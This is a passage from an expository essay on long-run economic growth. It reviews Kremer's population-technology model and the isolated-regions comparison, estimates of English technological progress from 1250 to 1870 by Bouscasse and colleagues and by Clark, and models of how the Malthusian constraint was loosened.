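growth of A = c · A^(−b) · N^λ

Here λ is the percentage by which the growth of technology rises when there are 1% more people. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work and may be above one if they stimulate each other. The parameter b measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. In the simple model, λ is one and b is zero.

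With income at subsistence, a population of N requires technology of A = ȳ · N^θ. Substituting this for A and dividing by θ gives

growth of N = (c · ȳ^(−b) / θ) · N^(λ − bθ)

The scale elasticity of population is therefore λ − bθ, and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than bθ.

If the land share θ is one third, technology has to improve by 26% to feed twice as many people on the same land. That improvement uses up some of the easier discoveries, which slows progress by an amount that depends on b. But twice as many people are then looking for new ideas, which speeds progress up by an amount that depends on λ. Growth accelerates if the extra people more than make up for the harder search. This is more likely when the land share is small, because a small improvement in technology then feeds many more people and makes the search only slightly harder.

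| λ | b | Scale elasticity with θ = 1/3 | Effect of a doubled population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | doubles |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | rises by 59% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/6 | rises by 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | no change |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1/2 | falls by 29% |

In the second row, a constant population would improve technology by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, much as Philippon found for modern productivity. Growth would still accelerate in a Malthusian economy. The fourth row's b is close to the 3.1 that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated from modern American data, according to Roodman. With λ at one, that value would mean almost no acceleration. But it may not have held for farmers and craftsmen, and the result also depends on θ, the land share, which might be as low as 0.1 if people also build up capital as their numbers grow. A b of 3.1 would then give a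 scale elasticity of about 0.7.

Population figures cannot separate λ from b, because many combinations give the same elasticity. For example, if λ is zero and b is −3, technology growth depends only on the level of technology, not on population, yet population still grows hyperbolically because it follows technology. Kremer rejects this case because technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, which should have raised its growth rate eightfold, and no such rise occurred. He uses a similar argument to exclude any negative b. Growth of income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. With a negative b, it should have risen by even more in the twentieth, to above 3.5%, but it did not reach that level.

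If b is zero or more and the scale elasticity is about one, then λ must be at least about one. To estimate both parameters, Kremer assumed that recent growth was steady, with technology improving by 2% a year and population growing by 1%. That gives a λ of 1.2 and a b of 0.6. The result is sensitive to these inputs. If technology improved by only 1% a year, both would be 1.5.

A λ above one means that people become more inventive as their number grows, despite any duplication. Kremer cites Simon Kuznets' observation that innovation is concentrated in cities, where people exchange ideas and specialise. A λ that high is plausible, but it is much more than the simple model requires. With b at 0.6 and θ at one third, λ only has to be above 0.2 for growth to accelerate.

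### The regression of growth on population

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between a million years ago and 1990. For each period, he compared the average population growth rate with the population at the start. If the model is right, a line through these points should slope upwards and pass through the origin. The line would be flat if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population.

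In Kremer's regression, each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.524 percentage points a year faster, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, and the regression explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. The slope hardly changed when only the periods after 200 BCE were used.

The table compares the growth that this slope implies with the growth in Kremer's data.

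| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth implied by the slope | Growth until the next figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.38% | 0.45% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

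From 1500 to 1960, the fitted line is never far from the actual growth rates. Before then it is sometimes wrong by a factor of five or more, but these errors are so small in percentage points that they barely affect the fit. They do greatly affect when the line predicts that population would become infinite. A population that started at 170 million in the year 1 and followed the line would have become infinite in about 1123, while one that started at 4 million in 10,000 BCE would take until about the year 37,700. The regression is therefore good evidence that large populations have grown faster than small ones, but much weaker evidence that the constant of proportionality stayed the same throughout.

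Kremer checked several ways in which the result could be spurious.

- **Errors in the population figures.** If a figure is too low by chance, growth up to the next figure looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Random errors of this kind work against the model. Errors that come from a compiler's theory could go either way. Kremer thought McEvedy and Jones had a different theory from his in mind, in which population levels off between great inventions, but his figures before 10,000 BCE come from Deevey, whose assumptions built in acceleration.
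- **Periods of very different length.** Some periods last ten years and one lasts 700,000. Plagues and wars average out over long periods, and the squared errors were indeed roughly proportional to one divided by the length. When he gave long periods more weight, the slope was 0.504 and the share of variation explained fell to 62%. The early periods were no noisier than the later ones once he allowed for their length.
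- **Two rising series that have nothing to do with each other.** These can look related merely because both rise. A standard test is whether the errors drift or return to zero. The test statistic was −4.25, just past the 1% threshold of −4.23.
- **Dependence on one dataset.** Three other series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, though one of them had only five observations. Europe, China and India each showed the same upward slope separately.

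The errors tended to go in the same direction in neighbouring periods. Kremer suspected a break at 200 BCE, with faster growth before it than the line implies, perhaps because people were still settling new land. The sources also change at that date, from archaeology to records such as the Roman and Chinese censuses, so the break may reflect the change in sources rather than a real change in growth. With data only up to 1960, he could find another break in 1800, which he thought might reflect an increase in inventiveness during the Industrial Revolution. That would give some support to those who see a jump in growth at that time.

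To show that the pattern is older than industry, Kremer points out that population grew much faster after 10,000 BCE than before, and faster again after the year 1. The first increase coincides with the start of farming, when Hanson says a new growth mode began. In the second, the growth rate only doubled, even though Kremer extends the last period to 1600 and the typical population was about twelve times as large.

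Kremer also estimated the scale elasticity directly instead of assuming it was one. His estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980, and he advised taking them "with a grain of salt". Roodman objects that the regression adds a random error to each period's growth as if the error arrived at the end of the period. In a model where population drives its own growth, a plague early in a period reduces the growth that follows, and the effect compounds. A model that is correct for five-year steps is therefore not correct for ten-year steps, and the stated margins of error are unreliable.

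Other explanations remain possible. Kremer admits that a variable growing exponentially over time can displace population from the regression if one can choose its growth rate, but he knew of few economic variables that had grown this way for so long. A different kind of evidence would help, ideally from societies that could not learn from each other.

### Five regions cut off by rising seas

The end of the last ice age provided something close to an experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. The five regions then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

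Technology levels in 1500 matched this ranking exactly. The Old World had the most advanced technology. In the Americas, the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians, on an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked several tools that mainland Australians had, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, which Kremer puts at about 680 square kilometres, the last people had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

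Kremer also calculated the population density his model predicts for each region. He gave every region the same starting density, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the value of g/θ that makes the prediction for the Old World in 1500 match its actual density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
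| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model explains why Australia and Tasmania had similar population densities, although Australia is over a hundred times the size of Tasmania. Both were too small for growth to start. The model's prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. The predicted density rises to about 0.2 if world population in 10,000 BCE was 10 million instead of 4 million and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region.

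These calculations deserve little weight. They require a g/θ more than six times the slope in the regression, a gap that Kremer attributes partly to the assumption that ideas did not cross between regions. The Old World figure is also extremely sensitive to g/θ. If g/θ were 1% lower, the model would give a density of 1.9 instead of 4.85, and if it were 1% higher, the model's population would become infinite before 1500.

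The ranking is more convincing. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance once in 24 times, and all five once in 120. The 1-in-24 result is barely significant by the usual 5% standard. The 1-in-120 result depends on Flinders Island, where a very small group could have died out after a few bad years whether or not it was inventing anything.

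The odds also don't explain why size mattered. A larger land mass has more inventors, but it also has more climates and more wild species that people might domesticate, the advantage Ashraf and Galor used to predict the start of farming. Five cases are too few to separate these effects. Tasmania also conflicts with the simple model, in which technology never declines, because its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill. Kremer suggests adding a rate at which know-how is lost, since small populations might fail to replace what they lose. Population size would then still matter, but for retaining knowledge as well as discovering it.

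Kremer adds Britain and Japan as less complete cases. Rising seas separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming to Britain around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. This pattern fits his model, though islands on the edge of a continent would tend to receive continental inventions late under almost any theory.

The comparison makes it hard to believe that technology advanced at the same pace in small and large societies. It cannot show that growth is proportional to population, or distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few jumps that large regions happened to make first.

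### The slowdown after 1960

The simple model cannot produce the decline in population growth since the 1960s. It assumes that population adjusts instantly whenever technology improves, so growth can only speed up. In Kremer's full model, population takes time to respond to income, and above some level of income, y*, further increases in income slow population growth, because higher wages make parents' time more expensive and families spend more on education.

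With these changes, income has to rise gradually. As population grows, technology advances faster, and population growth can keep up only if people are slightly better off than before.

This cannot go on forever, because population growth has a maximum rate. Once technology grows faster than that, income per person rises more quickly and passes y*, birth rates fall, and population stops growing in step with technology. The regression slope suggests roughly when this should happen. If the maximum is the 2.1% a year reached in 1968, the fitted line reaches it at 4 billion people. The growth rate actually peaked when the population was a little over 3.5 billion.

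The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Kremer took the maximum growth rate from the data and assumed, rather than derived, that birth rates fall at high incomes. He described the match with recent history as qualitative and left a numerical model of the demographic transition to others. Still, his account differs from von Foerster's fear of overcrowding and from the usual warnings about famine. In his model, the acceleration that produced hyperbolic population growth also ends it, by raising incomes until birth rates fall.

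The growth rate of technology afterwards depends on b. If b is zero, the rate keeps rising as long as population does and levels off when population stops growing. If b is positive, the rate may keep rising for a while, but with a steadily growing population it eventually settles at λ/b times the rate of population growth. With Kremer's values of 1.2 for λ and 0.6 for b, a population growing by 1% a year supports technological progress of 2% a year, and progress slows towards zero if population stops growing.

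## England from 1250 to 1870, the best-documented early case

World population figures are a poor guide to when progress sped up, but England has much better records. Economic historians can estimate labourers' real wages, population and the return on land for most decades since the thirteenth century. They can use wages and population together to try to tell whether people earned more because technology had improved or because there were fewer workers. England was also the first country to industrialise, so its records cover the transition that is hardest to fit with growth models.

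Bouscasse and colleagues used these records to estimate technological progress in England. In the final version of their study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, they conclude that technology did not advance between 1250 and 1600, then advanced by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

### The records and the disputes over them

The main source for the estimates is Clark's series of day wages for unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. These wages rose strongly from 1300 to 1450, then fell until 1600. They recovered somewhat in the seventeenth century, stagnated in the eighteenth and rose steeply after 1800. Robert Allen's series, which starts in 1770, puts the steep rise a few decades later. The difference matters for the debate over whether workers gained from early industrialisation but hardly affects estimates that cover six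 centuries.

Day wages track yearly income only if people work the same number of days each year. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated the number of days worked by dividing the pay of workers on annual contracts by Clark's day wages. The estimated number falls sharply after the Black Death, returns to its earlier level by the early seventeenth century and then rises far above it. Between 1270 and 1440 the day wage rose by 161%, but yearly income rose by only 70% because people worked about a third fewer days. Earlier estimates by Clark and Ysbrand Van Der Werf show much smaller changes in working days, and the question is still disputed.

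E. A. Wrigley and co-authors provide estimates of England's population from 1540. For earlier centuries, Clark used manorial records and tithing payments, which show how the population of villages changed but not how many people lived in England. To estimate the total, he assumed that productivity did not grow between 1520 and 1540. Bouscasse and colleagues could not use that assumption because they were studying when productivity began to grow. They took only the changes from Clark's data and used their model to estimate the total, starting from the presumption that the population peaked at 4.5 to 6 million before the Black Death.

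In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published estimates of gross domestic product (GDP) per person back to 1270. They found slow but steady growth from the start, whereas real wages show no upward trend before 1800.

### Fewer workers or better technology

The production function is the one from the Malthusian model, with L for the amount of labour and T for land. If competition makes employers pay workers what an additional worker adds to output, the real wage W is

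W = (1−θ) · A · (T/L)^θ

or, in logarithms,

log W = constant + log A − θ · log L

With a given technology, the wage falls as the number of workers rises. Economists call this relationship the labour demand curve. A plague moves the economy along the curve to fewer workers and a higher wage. Better technology shifts the whole curve up, so the same number of workers earn more.

High wages after a plague are therefore not evidence of progress. A better test is to compare wages at two dates with the same population. If the wages are equal, the curve relating wages to population has not moved.

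England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, then recovered, and by 1630 both population and real wages were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved in the meantime, the same population should have earned higher wages in 1630. Later in the seventeenth century population and wages began to rise together, which cannot happen along a fixed curve where wages fall as population grows.

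Bouscasse and colleagues estimated θ, the slope of this curve, at 0.70 using the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and which they treat as unrelated to the state of the economy. They divided the change in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in log population. They skipped the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level. At this slope, the 32% fall in population that they attribute to the Black Death raises wages by about 31%.

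Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the wage swings before 1600 almost entirely to population, but population seems to explain less than that. With a slope of 0.70, halving the population raises wages by about 62%, far less than the 161% rise between 1270 and 1440. Lower interest rates, which encouraged investment, could explain part of the gap. Technology may also have improved for a while. In their June 2021 draft, it is at its lowest just before the Black Death and peaks about a century later. But any such gain had disappeared by 1630, so it does not change the conclusion for the period as a whole.

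English wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although the estimates show technology advancing. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for keeping the gains of early industry, and historians call the period Engels' pause. In the model, rapid population growth is enough to explain the fall in wages, because it pushed them down about as fast as better technology raised them.

The method depends on wages reflecting what workers produced, which is a strong assumption for a country that still had serfs in 1300. The study uses builders' wages partly because builders were freer than villagers who owed labour to a lord. If employers always underpaid workers by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate would not change. If underpayment gradually diminished, the method would count the resulting rise in wages as technological progress, but the error would be small if the change was slow.

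### The full model

The simple equation ignores capital, so better barns and drained fields count as better technology. The full model therefore includes capital, K:

Y = A · T^θ · K^β · L^(1−θ−β)

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. England has no usable series for the capital stock before 1760, so Bouscasse and colleagues inferred it from the rates of return on farmland and on loans secured by property, since low returns imply that owners had already invested a lot. The slope of the labour demand curve is now θ/(1−β). With the slope still at 0.70, they estimate θ at 0.54 and β at 0.23.

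A second equation describes how population responds to income:

growth of N = constant + γ · log(income in the previous decade) + shocks

The parameter γ measures the strength of the Malthusian response. The shocks include plagues, which strike in some decades and kill a varying share of the population. Modelling population separately matters because better technology raises wages and, later, the number of workers. A line fitted through wages and population therefore would not give the slope of the labour demand curve.

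The model divides technology into a lasting part and temporary deviations, such as a run of bad harvests. The lasting part grows at an average rate that can change twice, first at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810. The paper uses Bayesian methods to estimate all the unknown quantities together. It starts with a wide range for each and finds which combinations best account for the observed wages, population and returns. This gives a probability for each possible growth rate and date.

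The most likely date for the first change is 1600, but the evidence for it is not strong. In the simpler version without capital, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59%, and before 1680 it is 73%. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Steinsson argues that knowing when growth began helps explain why it began, because it directs attention to events around that time. A start in 1600 would mean that growth began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists regard as its cause, but the simpler version leaves a 27% chance that growth began in 1680 or later.

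### Land's falling importance

Before steam power, England's energy came mostly from people, animals and firewood, all of which required land to grow food, fodder or trees. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, and coal supplied almost all of the increase. An economy that runs on coal can grow with much less additional land.

Bouscasse and colleagues therefore let θ and β change after 1760. Labour and capital grew very fast over the next century, yet land rents rose only modestly. If land had remained as important, competition for it should have driven rents much higher. The estimated θ falls from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, while β rises from 0.23 to 0.35.

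When these exponents change, A is no longer a good measure of technology, because its growth depends on the units used to measure labour. The paper replaces it with a Malmquist index, which compares how much output the old and new technologies would produce from the same inputs. The index is the geometric average of two such comparisons, one using the earlier inputs and one using the later inputs.

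The table gives their estimated growth of technology per decade, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | From about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 10) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| Capital added | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| Land's importance falls after 1760 (preferred) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

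In the preferred version, technology grew by 0.2% a year from 1600 and by 0.5% a year from 1810. It doubles in about 350 years at the first rate and about 140 years at the second.

The treatment of land affects the last column most. Progress speeds up by 13 percentage points a decade at the Industrial Revolution if land's importance (θ) is constant, but by only 3 points if it falls. About three-quarters of the apparent acceleration in technology therefore comes from assuming that land remained as important as before. With a constant θ, rapid population growth should have pushed wages down sharply, so only very fast progress can explain why they rose. With a falling θ, population growth lowers wages less, so slower progress can explain the same rise.

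The 5% figure leaves out a large part of what steam engines contributed in this model, which was to let population and capital grow without running short of land. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that one could call this gain productivity growth or structural change, depending on how detailed a model one uses. Someone asking how fast the whole economy could grow would want to include it either way.

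The size of the adjustment is uncertain because the exponents are uncertain. If θ is 0.54 and β is 0.23, landowners received more than half of all income before 1760 and workers less than a quarter. The landowners' share would be lower if labour cannot easily replace land, but the version of the model with changing exponents does not allow for this. In the model, labour's share also rises from 0.23 to 0.36 by 1860. That alone would raise wages by more than half with no change in output per worker, so an error in the early share would also affect the estimate of later progress.

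### How strongly population responded

The estimate of γ depends on the assumption about how many days people worked. If working days were constant, as the preferred version assumes, γ is 0.03, with a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.12. This range includes zero, so population may not have responded to income at all. If working days changed as Humphries and Weisdorf estimate, γ is 0.09, with a range from 0.05 to 0.14, which excludes zero.

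Before 1760, the population would have taken 356 years to recover half of a loss in the first case and 115 years in the second. By 1860 these times had risen to 560 and 240 years, because land mattered less and so a larger population depressed wages less.

How far steady progress can keep wages above subsistence depends on this response. If technology grows by μ a decade, the log wage eventually settles at

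μ/(θγ) + constant

Faster progress raises this wage, and a stronger population response lowers it. If working days are allowed to vary and the exponents stay at their pre-1760 values, progress of 3% a decade would eventually double wages, and 6% would quadruple them. If land's importance is instead set at its 1860 level, progress of 6% a decade would raise wages eighteenfold, even if birth rates had never fallen.

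England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, which provides a check on the model. Given the actual path of wages and working days, the version in which working days change reproduces most of this growth. That is some reason to prefer it for questions about population, although the main estimates of technology come from the version with constant days.

### How the estimates changed between drafts

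The study's earlier versions gave quite different results for the industrial period.

| Version | Growth per decade from 1600 | Growth per decade in the industrial period | Rise in technology from 1500 to 1850 | Importance of land | Days worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% | 18% | 440% | constant | changing |
| November 2022 | 3% | 4% | – | falls after 1760 | changing |
| March 2023 | 3% | 6% | 130% | falls after 1760 | changing |
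| Published, 2025 | 2% | 5% | 95% | falls after 1760 | constant |

The estimate for the industrial period fell from about 1.7% a year in the 2021 draft to 0.5% in the published paper, mainly because the published model allows land's importance to fall over time. A version of the draft's model that included capital gave 3% per decade for the earlier period and 14% for the industrial period. The published model gives similar figures, 3% and 16%, if land's importance is held constant. The model in the 2022 slides by Bouscasse and colleagues already allowed land's importance to fall, and its estimate for the industrial period was only 4% per decade, with a range from 2% to 7%.

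The next changes were smaller. The March 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues gave 3% and 6%, the same rates the published model gives when working days vary, so the switch to constant working days would account for the lower rates in the final version. Bouscasse and colleagues had also moved the second change in growth from the 1760s to 1810 and begun using the Black Death to measure the slope.

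These revisions are larger than the stated margins of error. The 95% range for growth after 1810 was 12% to 23% in the 2021 draft and is 3% to 8% in the published version, so the two do not overlap. Such ranges show how uncertain an estimate is if the model is right, but do not account for the possibility that another reasonable model would give a different answer. The finding of no growth before 1600 and slow growth afterwards is more reliable, since it appears in every version.

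The date of 1600 also became less certain. In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues compared how well different dates fit the data and wrote that dates before 1590 or after 1640 were clearly rejected, but the published probabilities leave a substantial chance of a date after 1640.

The revisions also weaken the evidence that progress jumped at the Industrial Revolution. The 2021 draft presented its sharp acceleration as evidence against Kremer's gradual one. In the published version, the ranges for the rates before and after 1810 overlap, at 1% to 4% and 3% to 8%. Even without that overlap, the model could not distinguish a jump from a gradual increase, because it allows the average growth rate to change only in steps. In the simplest version, estimated growth was 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. That looks more like a gradual increase than a single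 jump followed by a constant rate.

### Clark's efficiency estimates

Clark used a different method to estimate English productivity from 1209. If the economy gets more output from the same land, labour and capital, it can pay their owners more. He therefore calculated productivity growth as a weighted average of the growth in real wages, land rents and returns on capital. In his estimates, technology was no more advanced in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark wrote that the swings in his series, unless they were measurement error, "imply quite inexplicable fluctuations in the performance of the preindustrial economy".

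Allen's estimates for farming make this hard to believe. He subtracted the growth of inputs from the growth of output and found that agricultural productivity was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. He could do this for only a few years and one sector, but farming was a large part of the economy, so productivity elsewhere would have had to fall considerably for there to be no overall progress.

Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the difference to a mistake in Clark's better-known 2010 series, which creates a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected the mistake in 2016 and also introduced new data on land rents. Rents fell by 32% between 1250 and 1500 in the old data but rose by 45% in the new data. Because medieval rents are this uncertain, a productivity estimate that relies on them cannot be precise.

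Clark's weights are uncertain too. To calculate the share of income that went to workers, he assumed that they always worked 300 days a year and that 34% of the population was economically active. He had little data on the return on capital between 1370 and 1540, so he assumed a constant rate.

When Bouscasse and his co-authors put their own prices and shares into Clark's formula, they got almost the same result as with their model. The choice of formula therefore matters little, but the match is not independent support for their result, because their land rents before 1760 come from their model. The stronger argument for their approach is that it relies mainly on wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured economic data for these centuries.

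### The GDP estimates and growth before 1600

The two kinds of evidence are easier to reconcile for the plague years than for the sixteenth century. The plagues could raise GDP per person without technological progress, just as they raised wages. But as the population recovered between 1450 and 1600, GDP per person should have fallen again, as real wages did. If GDP per person kept growing, something else must have offset the effect of population growth.

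Better technology could explain the growth in GDP per person, but so could longer working hours. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that people worked more days as day wages fell, so yearly output per person need not have fallen as much as the day wage. More capital per worker would also have raised output per person. GDP per person could therefore have grown steadily with little or no technological progress, though this is harder to explain after 1450 than before.

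The GDP data can even support a start around 1600. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi combined Broadberry's figures with their own estimates of how many people worked in each sector. Bouscasse and colleagues report that the combined data show output per worker starting to rise in agriculture, industry and services around 1600, when the share of workers in farming also began its long decline. This evidence is useful because it relies on occupations and output rather than wages.

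England may still have made some progress before 1600. The upper end of the estimated range is 1% a decade, or 0.1% a year, which would have raised technology by about 42% between 1250 and 1600. This annual rate is several times the 0.02% inferred from world population before 1500, so the English estimates are consistent with slow progress in the world as a whole.

Uncertainty about England's medieval population is large enough by itself to hide such a rate. Suppose England had 4.5 million people in 1300 instead of 6 million. Wages in 1300 would then have been low despite less crowding, which implies worse technology at the start and more progress later. With a slope of 0.70, the simple equation would add about 0.07% a year to estimated progress between 1300 and 1600. The paper's results are very similar with Broadberry's lower population estimates, but that check is unlikely to settle differences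 of a few hundredths of a per cent.

### England and the world frontier

England had less than 1% of the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century, so its growth rate is weak evidence about the world average. It is a good measure of progress at the technological frontier only if England was at that frontier.

England was probably not at the technological frontier before 1600. Historians describe long periods of growth in Song China, the Islamic world and later Holland, and movable-type printing spread across Europe after 1450 while estimated English productivity was flat. The frontier could therefore have advanced without much effect on English wages. After 1600, part of England's growth may have been catching up. Skilled workers fleeing religious persecution brought continental techniques with them, and adopting these would have raised English productivity without adding to the world's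 knowledge.

Bouscasse and colleagues point out that their estimates also include gains from institutions, international trade and colonial exploitation, which are not technological. England's overseas trade expanded rapidly after 1600, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. A country can become richer by trading or exploiting colonies without learning how to produce more from its own resources.

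From 1600 to 1800, English technology grew by about 0.2% a year, slightly above the 0.07% to 0.17% inferred for the world between 1500 and 1750. If England was pulling ahead of most other countries, the world rate was more likely near the lower end of that range. But new American crops could have raised food production faster in China or Africa than in England. The English records are better evidence that progress sped up in at least one country before steam power than that it sped up worldwide in 1600.

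## How the Malthusian constraint was loosened

Between 1740 and 1860 England's population more than tripled, yet workers ended the period with higher wages. A Malthusian economy cannot do this for long. Rearranging the growth formula shows what could have changed:

growth of income per person = growth of A − θ × growth of N

Income per person rises faster if technology improves faster, if output depends less on land (a lower θ) or if population grows more slowly. All three changes happened, but at different times. Economists who have modelled the whole transition disagree about what started it and whether it continued an old acceleration or broke with the past.

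### When each change happened

Technology can raise income per person despite population growth because there is a limit to how fast population can grow. If that limit is 2% a year and θ is one third, technology that improves by more than 0.67% a year raises income per person however many children people have. If θ is one tenth, technology only has to improve by more than 0.2% a year.

The Malthusian constraint loosened gradually in Europe. Galor and Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997; final version 2000), put output growth in Western Europe at 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% from 1700 to 1820. Population grew two-thirds as fast as output in both periods, 40% as fast between 1820 and 1870, and only 20% as fast between 1929 and 1990. In Britain, growth in output per hour picked up late in the eighteenth century. Hansen and Prescott, in *Malthus to Solow* (1998), cite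 figures that put British output per hour, in 1985 prices, at $0.82 in 1700, $0.84 in 1780, $1.21 in 1820, $2.15 in 1870 and $18.55 in 1989.

Production also came to depend less on land. Land's estimated importance in English output fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860. Hansen and Prescott found that the value of US farmland fell from 88% of annual GDP in 1870 to 78% in 1900, 37% in 1929 and 9% in 1990. Europe also benefited from land elsewhere. During the nineteenth century, when incomes were already rising but families were still large, Europe imported grain from the Americas and Europeans emigrated there. Galor and Weil suggest that these "ghost acres", a term they take from the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, may have been crucial in letting Europe escape the Malthusian constraint.

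Birth rates were the last to change. Higher incomes at first led more people to marry and so raised fertility, while better nutrition lowered mortality. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. English births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 153.6 a year in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. This fall in birth rates as incomes rise is called the demographic transition, and Galor (2012) describes it as having spread across the world since the end of the nineteenth century.

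The link between income and births may have weakened long before it reversed. Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, find that English real wages had no trend until the end of the eighteenth century, but that the preventive check broke down in the middle of the seventeenth. If so, births in England stopped responding to income about two hundred years before they began to fall. However, Møller and Sharp find a strong preventive check until 1760.

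### A technology that needs no land

In Hansen and Prescott's model, people can make the same good in two ways. With the weights from their 1998 draft, the two production functions are

farm output = F · K^0.1 · N^0.6 · T^0.3

factory output = S · K^0.4 · N^0.6

where F and S are the levels of farm and factory technology. Farms need land and factories don't. Both technologies improve at constant rates that nothing in the model explains.

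At first S is so low that nobody runs a factory. A factory owner would have to pay workers what they could earn on a farm, and the output would not cover the cost. While everyone farms, population grows just fast enough to keep wages constant, and the return on capital is constant too. A factory's costs therefore stay the same while S rises, until factories become profitable. Labour and capital then move into them, and since factories need no land, population growth no longer lowers income. Any positive growth rate of S eventually causes this shift, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable.

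The simulation uses a growth rate for F that supports population growth of 0.3% a year, roughly England's rate before 1800, and one for S that matches income growth in rich countries since the Second World War. Three generations after the first factory opens, or about a century, less than 1% of labour and capital remains on farms. The value of land falls relative to output, as it did in America.

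In the model, the take-off is a sudden break from the earlier trend. Income is flat and population grows at a constant rate until factories open, so a forecaster with perfect data on both would have had no warning. But Hansen and Prescott built the break into the model. Their numbers imply that farm technology improves by 0.09% a year and factory technology by 1.2%, and that factory technology was already improving at this modern rate before any factories existed. In the thousand years before the first one opened, factory technology (S) would have risen about 150,000-fold. Roodman's complaint about Hanson's sum of exponentials, that every later revolution is present from the start, applies here too. The model can explain when people began to benefit from fast progress, but it assumes the fast progress rather than explaining it.

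The demographic transition is also an input to Hansen and Prescott's model. They assumed that population growth rises with income until living standards have doubled, at which point the population doubles every 35 years. Population growth then slows until living standards are 18 times their original level. They based this on data for world regions since 1750 and say that their theory does not explain why the transition happens.

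*Capital substitution in an industrial revolution* (Berg and Staley, 2015) goes further towards explaining the faster progress. In its model, people learn by producing, and productivity grows faster when capital has a larger share in production, as it does in industry. Industrial goods slowly become easier to substitute for farm goods in making capital. This produces two long periods of constant growth, with a rapid, roughly tenfold acceleration between them. The pattern is close to Hanson's picture of growth modes, and it shows that growth can jump without a sudden cause.

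### Schooling and smaller families

Galor and Weil tried to explain the fall in births. They start from the economist Theodore Schultz's 1964 argument about farmers. Where methods have not changed for generations, school is of little use because children learn all they need by watching their parents. Faster progress makes schooling more valuable, because what parents know goes out of date and children who can assess new methods for themselves have an advantage.

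Parents in the model divide their time between work and children, and a child who goes to school takes more of that time. Suppose reasonably well-off parents spend 30% of their time on children and an unschooled child takes 15%. Each parent then has two children, and because the model has one parent per child, the population doubles every generation. If schooling doubles the time per child, each parent has one child and the population stays constant.

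Poor parents first have to earn enough to live on, and can spend only their remaining time on children. If subsistence takes 85% of a parent's time, the rest is enough to raise one unschooled child. If better technology cuts subsistence to 80%, the rest is enough for 1.33. Progress therefore leads to larger families among the poor, as Malthus thought. Above a certain income, only the effect of schooling remains, and faster progress leads to smaller families.

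The model also includes Kremer's link from population to ideas, in which larger populations produce more of them, and Galor and Weil add that educated people make technology advance faster. While the population is small, progress is too slow for any parent to invest in schooling. Population growth speeds up progress a little, but income stays at subsistence. At some population size, progress becomes fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Schooling then speeds up progress, which raises the value of schooling further, and the economy leaves the Malthusian state for good. Families grow for a while because the gain in income outweighs the cost of schooling, but later they shrink.

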